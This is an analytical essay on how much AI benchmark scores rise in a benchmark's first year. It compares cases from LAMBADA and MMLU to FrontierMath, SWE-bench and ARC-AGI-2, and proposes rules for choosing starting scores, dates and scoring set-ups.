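A forecaster will rarely know a benchmark's true ceiling on launch day. For most purposes, it seems best to use 100% as the ceiling for every benchmark and give a second figure for those that someone has audited.

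### The starting score

LAMBADA has three plausible starting scores: the best trained model in the original paper, the best result of any kind in that paper, and the best score Chu and colleagues later got with a simple method.

| Starting score | Points gained by 49.0% | Share of the gap to 100% | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 0.1% | 48.9 | 49% | 6.87 |
| Capitalised word at random, 7.3% | 41.7 | 45% | 2.50 |
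| Later n-gram model with cache, 11.8% | 37.2 | 42% | 1.97 |

In points the choice makes a moderate difference, but in log-odds the first figure is more than three times the last.

The best score in the introducing paper is the right starting point for a prior, with a note where no trained model produced it. A forecaster on launch day doesn't have a later score to use. There is a case for using a later score when one exists, because a weak launch score makes the next result look like a leap. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews literature in which inadequate baselines are a familiar complaint. But if new benchmarks also tend to come with weak baselines, the base rate should include the easy gains from fixing them.

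An ability can also exist well before it appears in the published record because nobody has tested the model that has it. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Minerva, lists 6.9% as the best published score on MATH. The team also tested OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already public, and it scored 19.1%. So 12 of the 43 points were available to anyone who tried that model with a suitable prompt.

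### Which results count

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva on MATH | 33.6% | 50.3% | One answer, or the most common of 64 |
| GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 25% | 29% | Usual limit on text length, or ten times that |
| GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 29% | 46% | One run, or credit if any of 32 runs is right |
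| o3-mini on FrontierMath | 11% | 32% | Epoch AI's set-up, or OpenAI's with a Python tool |

Minerva's 50.3% comes from a majority vote over repeated samples, a method that also works on real problems because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. GPT-5's 46% counts a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds, and picking out the right attempt would require the answer key. I would include majority-vote scores and exclude scores that credit any correct attempt. Counting only single answers would reduce the rise on MATH from 43.4 points to 26.7.

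The 21-point gap for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, comes from the online post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. That is more than scores on many benchmarks rise in a year. Web access can matter too. In Epoch AI's records, the only model that could search the web solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. But a ban on all tools would be arbitrary, because FrontierMath's own rules let models run Python. It's simplest to follow each benchmark's rules and note the set-up used where the rules don't specify one.

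Fine-tuning needs the same treatment. Most of the jump in LAMBADA scores depended on specially collected training passages. The launch score on MATH came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, while GPT-3 without fine-tuning got 5.2%. Excluding fine-tuned systems would therefore change both the starting scores and the later scores.

An unreleased model's score should count from the day it is published, since the aim is to predict the published record. It still helps to note what the developer knew about the test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to all 290 private problems in the first three tiers, but to only 237 of the solutions. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro before its release, and the model solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the other 53. The difference was not statistically significant.

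### The date and the twelve-month window

A benchmark can have several possible starting dates. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first presented its collection of expert-level questions in a January 2025 preprint. The final set of 2,500 questions dates from April 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, came out on January 29, 2026. Measuring from the journal date would leave out the first year of the benchmark's use.

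The later result can also have more than one date. The 49% that Chu and colleagues reached on LAMBADA could count from month four, eight or ten, depending on whether one uses the first preprint, the revised one or the conference paper. All three dates fall within a year, so the first-year gain is the same, but for a result near the edge of the window, the choice could determine whether it is included.

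Where the time window ends matters for MATH because its whole jump came in month sixteen. In a strict twelve-month window, LAMBADA gained more than 40 points and MATH gained none, although their scores rose by almost the same amount. Spreading MATH's jump evenly over sixteen months would give it a first-year gain of about 33 points, but a forecaster who predicted the resulting score of 40% for March 2022 would have been wrong.

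So the zero should stay, but a collection should also record what happened in the second year. Otherwise a forecaster might conclude that progress on MATH was slow. Using a 24-month window for everything would include both jumps, but it would exclude every benchmark that appeared after December 2024.

For a benchmark less than a year old, the gain so far is a lower bound on the first-year gain, because the best score can only go up. Including the young benchmarks that have already risen a lot, while waiting for the rest, biases the result upward. Suppose that 5 of 10 older benchmarks gained at least 20 points in their first year, and that 2 of 6 younger ones have already done so. Adding only those two gives 7 out of 12, or 58%. Treating all six as finished gives 7 out of 16, or 44%, which is too low if any of the other four gain 20 points within their first year. Using only the older benchmarks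 gives 50%, from fewer cases but without either error.

### Rules for the collection

1. Start the clock when the introducing paper first became public, usually as a preprint. Date later scores by the first public version known to contain them.
2. Take the best score in the introducing paper as the launch score, even if it came from a simple guessing rule, and note when it did.
3. Take the highest score that anyone published within twelve months on the full test under the benchmark's rules. For LAMBADA this is 51.6%, not the better-known 49%.
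4. Count tools and fine-tuning unless the benchmark's rules forbid them. Count majority votes, but not credit for any one success among many attempts.
5. Count unreleased models from the date of the published score, and note any special access their developers had to the test.
6. Give the gain in points first, then the share of the gap to 100%. Add the change in log-odds if the launch score is at least 1%, and a second share if an audit has found a lower ceiling.
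7. Correct multiple-choice scores for guessing before comparing their gains in points or log-odds with those on open questions.
8. Keep corrected or expanded versions of a benchmark separate from the original.
9. Calculate base rates only from benchmarks with a full twelve months of results. List younger ones separately as lower bounds, and note large jumps that came in the second year.

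## First-year gains on benchmarks introduced from 2016 to 2022

A benchmark is included in this half of the sample if the paper that introduced it reported a large gap between the best system and people, and a dated best score is available from about twelve months later. Five benchmarks meet both conditions, including LAMBADA, MMLU and MATH.

The other two are SQuAD and SWAG. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of text from the article. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) is built from video captions, and a model must choose which of four sentence endings describes what happens next.

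| Benchmark | Introduced | Launch score | Best at 12 months | Best at 24 months | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | June 2016 | 7.3% | 51.6% | 55.7% | 86% |
| SQuAD | June 2016 | 51.0% | 82.7% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| SWAG | August 2018 | 59.2% | 86.3% or more | missing | 88% |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 49% | 67.5% or more | 89.8% |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 50.3% | 40% to 90% |

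"Or more" marks a score set well before the window ended, which another system may have beaten later in the window. SWAG's 86.3% dates from its second month, and MMLU's 67.5% was the best score in its twenty-first month.

The next table shows the first-year gains. SWAG, like MMLU, has four options per question, so the table also corrects their gains for guessing.

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Gain corrected for guessing | Share of the gap to 100% | Change in log-odds, corrected |
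|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 44.3 | 44.3 | 48% | 2.61 |
| SQuAD | 31.7 | 31.7 | 65% | 1.52 |
| SWAG | 27.1 | 36.1 | 66% | 1.67 |
| MMLU | 5 | 7 | 9% | 0.33 |
| MATH | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The order of the top three depends on the measure, but the split between them and the bottom two doesn't.

### SQuAD: a weak start and a quick climb

SQuAD gives partial credit. Its main score, F1, combines the share of the system's words that belong to the right answer with the share of the right answer's words that the system included. If the answer is "19 October 1512" and a system outputs "October 1512", the first share is 1, the second is 2/3, and F1 is 80%. Because the overall test score averages this partial credit across all questions, its log-odds are only roughly comparable to those for the other benchmarks.

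Rajpurkar and colleagues got the launch score by running logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on a large set of hand-designed features. Their system chose only among phrases that a grammar program had marked out in the text. Only 77.3% of the right answers were phrases of that kind, which limited how high the system could score, so neural networks were an obvious next thing to try. The published version of the paper mentions one that scored 70.3% within four months of the dataset's release.

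On Stanford's public SQuAD leaderboard, the best score rose from 77.0% in late October 2016 to 80.4% on November 1, and then to 82.7% in May 2017. About 29 of the 32 points gained in the first year therefore came in the first five months. The true twelve-month figure could be a little higher if some teams later replaced their early entries with improved ones. The 82.7% score came from an ensemble, which combines the answers of several trained models. The best entry labelled as a single model scored 79.8%.

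The date when systems "reached human level" on SQuAD depends on which human score and which metric is used. Rajpurkar and colleagues put human F1 at 86.8%, and a system passed that in November 2017. The leaderboard, which uses a slightly revised version of the dataset, lists human F1 as 91.2%, and no system passed that until September 2018. On exact match, which gives no partial credit, a system first passed the human score in January 2018. The time taken to match people could therefore be reported as anything from 17 to 27 months.

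### SWAG and BERT

In one SWAG question, a woman on stage takes a seat at a piano. The correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one wrong ending is that she smiles with someone as the music plays.

A language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption. Zellers and colleagues then trained a set of simple classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones by stylistic features such as length and word choice. They replaced the generated endings that the classifiers easily detected with harder ones, and repeated this until the classifiers did little better than chance. Finally, crowdworkers removed endings that were gibberish or too plausible. LAMBADA was built earlier with a similar kind of filter.

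*BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model of that name, came out about two months after SWAG and reports a score of 86.3% on it, 27.1 points above the launch score. That was higher than the scores of a single crowdworker (82.8%) and the SWAG paper's first author, who served as the expert (85.0%), but lower than that of a majority vote of five crowdworkers (88%). These human scores come from only 100 questions.

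BERT's developers pretrained it on a large amount of ordinary text, mostly Wikipedia and books, then fine-tuned it on SWAG. The launch system also used word representations from an earlier pretrained model, ELMo, but training on SWAG left ELMo unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusted the whole BERT network to the task.

OpenAI's first GPT model, released two months before SWAG, worked the same way and scored 78.0%, 8.3 points below BERT. So anyone who fine-tuned an existing model could have gained about 19 of the 27 points, or roughly 70%, on the day SWAG launched. On LAMBADA, the equivalent share was about four-fifths.

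In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) then investigated what BERT had learned by training and testing it on versions of SWAG with some of the information missing.

| What BERT was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words in random order | 60.4% |

In the last row, BERT was given only the endings, with their words shuffled, yet it still beat the launch score. It mostly recognised how the machine-written endings differed from the human ones. When Zellers and colleagues used BERT as the filter, the old generator's endings were so distinctive that BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, however many replacements they tried. With endings from GPT, its accuracy fell below 30%.

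The best score still rose by 27.1 points, but this means that flaws in a dataset can raise the first-year gain. The SWAG paper had warned that subtle traces of this kind probably remained, so a forecaster who read it in August 2018 had a reason to expect a quick rise.

HellaSwag was the repaired version of SWAG, with longer passages, better machine-written endings and BERT as the filter. BERT scored 47.3% on it, against 95.6% for people. A copy of BERT trained on the original SWAG scored only 34.6%, not far above the 25% that guessing gives. Within a few months, RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer and on more text, scored about 85%. The first-year gain was therefore about 38 points, on a benchmark designed to resist this type of model.

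### MMLU and scale

MMLU has no large training set, and many of its questions test factual knowledge in law, medicine and dozens of other subjects. A better method of choosing among the options helps little if the system has never encountered the relevant fact. When the benchmark came out in September 2020, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-3 scored 44%, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence.

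MMLU scores rose little in the next twelve months. The 5-point gain in the table comes from a later version of the MMLU paper, which lists 49% for UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other sets of questions. Planned Obsolescence still uses 44% as the starting point for the mid-2021 forecasts, which would make the gain zero.

The best score then rose quickly, to 60% with DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021, 67.5% with its Chinchilla in March 2022, and 86.4% with GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4's score was 3.4 points below the 89.8% estimated for experts in each subject.

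People usually credit these gains to scale, which is right if scale includes the amount of training text as well as the size of the model. Gopher had more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than GPT-3. Chinchilla had a quarter as many as Gopher, but DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text.

Only a few organisations could afford to train models like these, so new ones appeared at long and irregular intervals. Steinhardt's group counted six language models from the start of 2019 to mid-2022 that set records across a broad range of tasks, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance that none arrives in a given year is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. On a benchmark that depends on them, neither a first year without progress nor a large jump a few months later should be very surprising.

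The result also depends on the starting date. Some people date MMLU from January 2021, when the final version of the paper appeared, which puts Gopher's 60% score within the first year.

### MATH and Minerva

The MATH paper came out in early March 2021, and Minerva's result followed on June 30, 2022, in the sixteenth month, so the strict first-year gain is zero. Planned Obsolescence dates MATH to January 2021, which would put Minerva's result even further past the first year.

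Minerva is PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, trained further on scientific papers and web pages that contain mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested PaLM without that training, so their results show roughly how much of Minerva's performance came from the further training and how much from PaLM itself.

| System | Score on MATH | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, at launch | 6.9% | |
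| PaLM, writing out its steps | 8.8% | 1.9 |
| Minerva, one answer per problem | 33.6% | 24.8 |
| Minerva, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% | 16.7 |

Training on mathematical text made the biggest difference. PaLM had several hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and wrote out its working, but it scored less than two points higher on MATH. This fits the MATH paper's finding that increasing model size alone raised scores very slowly.

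Size and written steps mattered more than they appear to in the table, because each ingredient's contribution depends on the order in which the ingredients are added. The version of Minerva with 62 billion parameters scored about 7 points less than the one with 540 billion, although both had the extra training. The majority vote also relies on written steps, because a model that works through a problem 64 times can make different mistakes each time and still reach the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

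Minerva's main components were only beginning to be published by the end of MATH's first year, which also explains the timing. Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022 and self-consistency, the majority-vote method, in March, and PaLM followed in April. For LAMBADA and SWAG, by contrast, suitable models existed before the benchmarks did.

A forecaster could have made some use of that difference. In March 2021, a forecaster could have confirmed that no known method did well on similar problems, which would have justified a higher probability of almost no gain in the first year. That wouldn't have helped much in predicting the date of the jump. If Google had finished Minerva four months earlier, MATH would have had the second-largest first-year gain in the sample instead of the smallest.

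### The slow years of ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in November 2019 under the name ARC, is the best-known example of a benchmark that stayed hard. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet didn't test any AI systems in his paper, so ARC-AGI-1 has no launch score and can't be included in the sample.

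Its history is still a useful check on the other cases. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. At the end of 2023 the best score on the hidden tasks was about 33%, a gain of 13 points in three and a half years. MATH and MMLU went from hard to nearly solved in the same period. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 76% in December 2024.

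This is partly because every hidden task has its own rule, so a system gains less from training on thousands of similar examples, which was how scores rose on SQuAD and SWAG. Language models of the time also did badly on the grids. The competition rules mattered too, because entries had to run offline on limited hardware, which excluded the largest commercial models. Relatively few people worked on the benchmark until 2024, when a new contest offered more than a million dollars in prizes. As with LAMBADA's flat second year, it's hard to separate the effect of the tasks' difficulty from the effect of the lack of effort.

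Even on ARC-AGI-1, scores rose faster in the first year than just afterward. If we take the starting score as roughly zero, they rose about 20 points within seven months and then almost stopped rising.

### The distribution

Because there are only five benchmarks, the quartiles are the second-lowest and second-highest values. The table gives the gains in points over three windows, without the correction for guessing.

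| | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 16 | 23.5 |
| Lower quartile | 5 | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Median | 27.1 | 34.3 | 38.7 |
| Upper quartile | 31.7 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Highest | 44.3 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| Gained over 40 points | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gained under 10 points | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the first year, only LAMBADA gained more than 40 points, while MMLU and MATH gained less than 10. Correcting for guessing raises the median gain from 27.1 to 31.7 points, but one benchmark still gains more than 40 and two still gain less than 10.

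Extending the window from twelve months to sixteen adds Gopher's score on MMLU and Minerva's on MATH, and every benchmark then has a gain of at least 10 points. The sixteen-month column isn't a fair basis for a forecast, because anyone who picks that window already knows when the jumps happened. But it does show that the two small first-year gains were mostly due to timing.

These frequencies are very rough. Even if the five cases were independent draws, one in five would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%. The cases aren't fully independent, since progress on both MMLU and MATH depended on the same generation of language models.

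Two more benchmarks, with rounder figures, provide a check. Scores rose about 38 points on HellaSwag in the first year, and on SuperGLUE they rose about 18 points, from about 71% in May 2019 to about 89% a year later. Including these two, the median of the seven first-year gains is still 27.1 points. One of the seven gains was more than 40 points, and two were less than 10.

SuperGLUE also shows why dated scores are better than summaries. Contextual AI, which builds language-model products, wrote in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) that systems saturated GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, within a year, and SuperGLUE even faster. Lifland recalled that SuperGLUE was beaten after about a year and a half. Both accounts are defensible, because a Google model came within a point of the human score after five months, but no system passed that score until January 2021, more than a year later.

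GLUE, DROP and TruthfulQA are not included here because they lack a usable pair of scores. GLUE got a human score only after launch. DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, has no dated twelve-month score in this sample. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its launch result came from people judging free-form answers, while many later results use a multiple-choice version.

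All five benchmarks in the sample are now saturated. On SQuAD, for instance, the best score reached 95.7% by July 2021, well above both estimates of human performance.

The clearest difference between the fast and slow first years is the amount of training data. Researchers could train on about 1.6 million passages for LAMBADA, more than 80,000 questions for SQuAD and 73,000 for SWAG, and all three gained at least 27 points. HellaSwag, with some 40,000 training questions, also fits the pattern. Of the slower benchmarks, MATH had only 7,500 training problems, and MMLU mainly tested what a model had already learned elsewhere. A large training set lets any group with a decent model try for the record in the first week, while gains on a benchmark without one may not come until the next big general-purpose model is released.

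The three fast cases are also the three oldest, so their period, rather than their large training sets, could explain the fast gains. Contextual AI links the two explanations by noting that after GPT-3 showed a model could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, researchers increasingly tested models without fine-tuning them, and progress on the newer benchmarks looked slightly less steep. It adds that the newer benchmarks were much harder, so the change in testing can't fully explain the slower start. Five cases are too few to settle which factor mattered more, but a forecaster can check for a large training set when a benchmark is released.

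## First-year gains on benchmarks introduced from 2023 to 2026

The second half of the sample has eight benchmarks from 2023 to 2025, chosen by nearly the same rule as the first half. Only three have a measured human score. For the other five, the evidence of a large gap between people and AI is that a person had written or found a solution to every task, while the best system at launch solved few of them.

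Five of the eight benchmarks consist of short questions or puzzles. Two of these, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), were mentioned earlier. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, ZeroBench has 100 hard questions about images, and ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles than its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1. The other three benchmarks consist of practical tasks. In SWE-bench, the system must fix a reported fault in a software project. In Cybench, it must break into a deliberately vulnerable program, and in *OSWorld* (2024), it must carry out one of 369 tasks on an ordinary computer.

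| Benchmark | Introduced | Launch score | Best at 12 months | Best at 24 months | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2.0% | 22.1% | 33.8% or more | none |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% | 78.3% | 93.8% | about 70% |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12.2% | 38.1% | 72.6% or more | 72% |
| Cybench | August 2024 | 17.5% | 35% or more | 82% or more | none |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 2% | 32% | 50% or more | none |
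| HLE | January 2025 | 8.0% | 50.0% | not yet | none |
| ZeroBench | February 2025 | 0% | about 12% | not yet | none |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 4% | 84.6% | not yet | 60% to 100% |

As before, "or more" marks a score from well before the end of the window. The 35% and 82% for Cybench and the 72.6% for OSWorld are the year-end figures that Epoch AI used to score a forecasting survey. The OSWorld figure comes from a repaired version of the test, so it isn't strictly comparable with the launch score. On ARC-AGI-2, the average test-taker got about 60%, but each task was solved by at least two people.

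| Benchmark | Gain in points | Gain corrected for guessing | Share of the gap to 100% | Change in log-odds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 84% | 4.88 |
| HLE | 42.0 | 42.0 | 46% | 2.44 |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.5 | 52.7 | 65% | 2.39 |
| FrontierMath | 30 | 30 | 31% | 3.14 |
| OSWorld | 25.9 | 25.9 | 29% | 1.48 |
| SWE-bench | 20.1 | 20.1 | 21% | 2.65 |
| Cybench | 17.5 or more | 17.5 or more | 21% or more | 0.93 or more |
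| ZeroBench | about 12 | about 12 | 12% | not defined |

Several of these tests are now close to saturation. CodingFleet, a software blog, lists a best GPQA Diamond score of 94.5% for June 2026. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled the same month lists 85.4% on the repaired OSWorld and 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench.

### FrontierMath and the o3 result

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author later wrote problems for the hardest tier, recalls a feeling at the launch that the benchmark would be safe for years. On December 20, about six weeks later, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. (Epoch AI's survey table has 24%.)

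Nobody outside OpenAI could check this, because o3 was not yet available. Epoch AI also had no finished set of problems with solutions hidden from OpenAI and was still preparing one in January 2025, according to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored only 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own test. *Nobody's Perfect*, a news article on the discrepancy with OpenAI's result, quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI might have used a better set-up around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. According to the version history on systems-analysis.ru, the original FrontierMath paper covered 119 problems, OpenAI tested o3 on a set of 180, and the collection reached 300 in February 2025. Epoch AI's April test used 290 of those.

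The different problems can't explain the whole difference in scores. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 right answers. Even if o3 had solved none of the 110 added problems, those 45 would have given it 15.5% on the larger set. The remaining difference must come from the set-up, the computing time or the model itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, said that every version of o3 OpenAI released was smaller than the one the foundation had tested in December.

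In Epoch AI's own tests, scores rose more gradually. The original o1 got 9%, o4-mini reached 19% in April 2025, and GPT-5 reached 25% in August. With a longer limit on its text, GPT-5 got 29% in October. The score that OpenAI announced in week six took about nine months to appear in independent tests. This delay matters a great deal for a three-month forecast but very little for a one-year forecast. The first-year gain is 27 points in Epoch AI's tests alone. It is 30 points under this collection's rules, which also count the 32% that OpenAI reported in January 2025 for o3-mini with a Python tool.

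### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

The best HLE score rose from 8.0% to 74.2% over 22 months, but the two scores were measured under different conditions. Phan and colleagues tested models without tools at launch. Anthropic's 74.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, was measured with tools, typically web search and code execution.

| Date | System | Without tools | With tools |
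|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | | 26.6% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | | 44.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0% | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6% | 50.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | | 74.2% |

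By the end of the first year, in January 2026, the best score had risen 42 points with tools and 33 without. This collection uses scores achieved with tools unless a benchmark forbids tools, so the sample uses 42, but a forecaster asked about scores without tools should use 33. The best score rose another 24 points in the ten months after January 2026.

Tools made a large difference at first. Deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering, scored 26.6% about ten days after HLE appeared, more than three times the launch score. The advantage from tools has since shrunk, from 13 points for Grok 4 to 5.5 for Mythos 5 and, by Vellum's figures, about 4 for Fable 5.1. Most HLE questions are public, so a system with web search might find a discussion of the exact question, although Phan and colleagues keep a private set to check for this kind of problem.

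About 14% of the questions include an image, and some scores exclude those questions. *ReThinker* (2026), for example, uses 2,158 text-only questions. Grok 4 Heavy passed 50% on the text-only questions in July 2025, five months before any system reached 50% on the full test. In the original paper, o3-mini scored 13.4%, but only on the text questions, because it can't process images. Using that as the launch score would reduce the first-year gain by more than five points.

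### SWE-bench and its subsets

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects, along with the changes programmers made to resolve them. A system gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and must write its own change. It succeeds if the project's tests then pass, including at least one that failed before.

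The launch score of 1.96% came from Claude 2, in a set-up that made the tasks harder than necessary. The models could not browse the project or run anything. A typical project had about 3,000 files, too many for any model to read, so a search program picked out a few that shared words with the task description. For almost half the tasks, it picked none of the files that the real fix had changed. Claude 2 scored 4.8% when given the right files, and 5.9% when most of the irrelevant code was also hidden.

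The paper's current version also lists 3.79% for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released five months after the benchmark, so a reader could mistake this later result for the launch score.

Most of the first year's progress came from letting models search files, run tests and try again. GPT-4 Turbo, released within a month of the benchmark's launch, solved 1.3% of the tasks with the original search program. In spring 2024 it solved 12.5% with SWE-agent, which some of the same Princeton researchers built to give models commands for exploring and editing code. That change accounts for about half of the first-year gain. The best first-year score on the full set was 22.1%, from a coding agent called Honeycomb in August 2024.

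By then researchers were moving to smaller versions of the test. Jimenez and colleagues had made a subset called Lite, with 300 tasks that were more self-contained, to make the test cheaper to run and less intimidating. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers had checked each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500 of the ones that passed. The remaining tasks were fairer but also easier to solve. Honeycomb scored 40.6% on Verified, against 22.1% on the full set.

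A chart that starts with 2.0% on the full set and then switches to scores on Verified shows a first-year gain of about 39 points, but the gain on the full set was 20 points. Such charts are common because almost nobody reported results on the full set after 2024.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified was 33.2% at launch. After a year it was 80.2%, from Claude Sonnet 4, with a scoring model that didn't see the answers choosing among several attempts at each task. The best single-attempt score was 74.9%, from GPT-5. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It was common to omit a few tasks that wouldn't run properly, but GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks.

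In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve reliably. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another, the tests check for three issues that the original programmers fixed together, but the description covers only one.

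OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 could write out the exact fix for one task from a short hint, and models from Anthropic and Google showed similar recall. In another task, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that such a setting had been added around that time, and included it.

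If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6%, but Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% four months later. It failed only about 22 tasks, so it passed at least 60 of the 82 in which OpenAI had found serious faults. Some of those tasks may have been difficult rather than impossible, and a strong model can sometimes guess what an unfair test checks for. Another obvious explanation is that the model memorized the published fixes. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each of these contributed, so the rise from 80.9% to 95.5% is weak evidence of progress in programming.

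The tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes for 95 of the tasks and would have rejected many that passed the tests.

Few of these problems affect the first-year gain of 20.1 points, which was measured on the full set when scores were far below any ceiling. If anything, faulty tests reduced that gain.

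### The fastest case and the slowest

ARC-AGI-2 has by far the largest first-year gain in the sample. Extra computing had raised o3's score on the previous version of the benchmark from 76% to 87.5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC-AGI-2's designers then made puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context, and estimated that that version of o3 would score about 4%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54% by December 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026.

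As on ARC-AGI-1, results depended heavily on the resources a system could use. In the foundation's contest, which had similar limits on hardware, the best program reached only 24% by November 2025. Using that as the twelve-month score would give ARC-AGI-2 an ordinary gain of about 20 points.

Scores on ZeroBench rose most slowly. Its creators rewrote and discarded questions until every leading model scored zero, and nearly a year later the best models got about 12%. The questions typically require several separate observations, such as reading small print, counting objects and calculating with the results. The creators also broke each question into about three steps, and at launch the best model got about 24% of these right. If the steps were independent, a model with that accuracy would get all three right 1.4% of the time, and it would need to get about half of the steps right to reach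 12%. A model's accuracy on the steps can therefore double while its score on the full questions stays low.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index may rise even more slowly. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields like architecture, animation and game design, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best system scored 2.5% at launch in October 2025 and about 4% a few months later. The index is left out of this sample because it has no dated twelve-month score, which probably makes first-year gains look a little faster than they should.

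ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn to play unfamiliar games without instructions. The leading models scored under 1%, though people can finish all the games. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 took a clear lead in the summer, but the benchmark has not yet been out for a full year. Comparisons between models may also be incomplete, because the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified test on Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*.

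### What changed after 2022

The baselines in the LAMBADA paper did not include the kind of model that soon did best on the benchmark. Benchmark makers today can usually pay to test the leading general models before launch, so existing models are less likely to produce large gains afterwards. Better tools can still add a lot within months, as SWE-agent and deep research show. AI companies now also test each new model on a standard list of benchmarks and publish the results on the day they release it. LAMBADA went thirteen months without a new record, perhaps because few people were trying. A gap that long on one of the standard benchmarks would be much stronger evidence that the tasks are hard.

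Benchmark creators also filter questions against the leading models. Paperno and colleagues filtered LAMBADA with language models that were simple even for 2016, but HLE contributors had to test each question on several of the best models available. A question advanced only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached human reviewers, who helped reduce them to 2,500.

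The filter lowers the launch score more when models answer consistently. If a model scores 10% on a pool of questions and always gives the same answers, the filter removes every question it can answer, and it scores 0% on the rest. If it instead has a 10% chance of getting any question right on each attempt, the filter removes a tenth of the questions and the model still scores 10% on the others. Real models fall between these two cases. Phan and colleagues attribute the non-zero scores on HLE to this kind of randomness, and warn that small changes near zero are not strong signs of progress.

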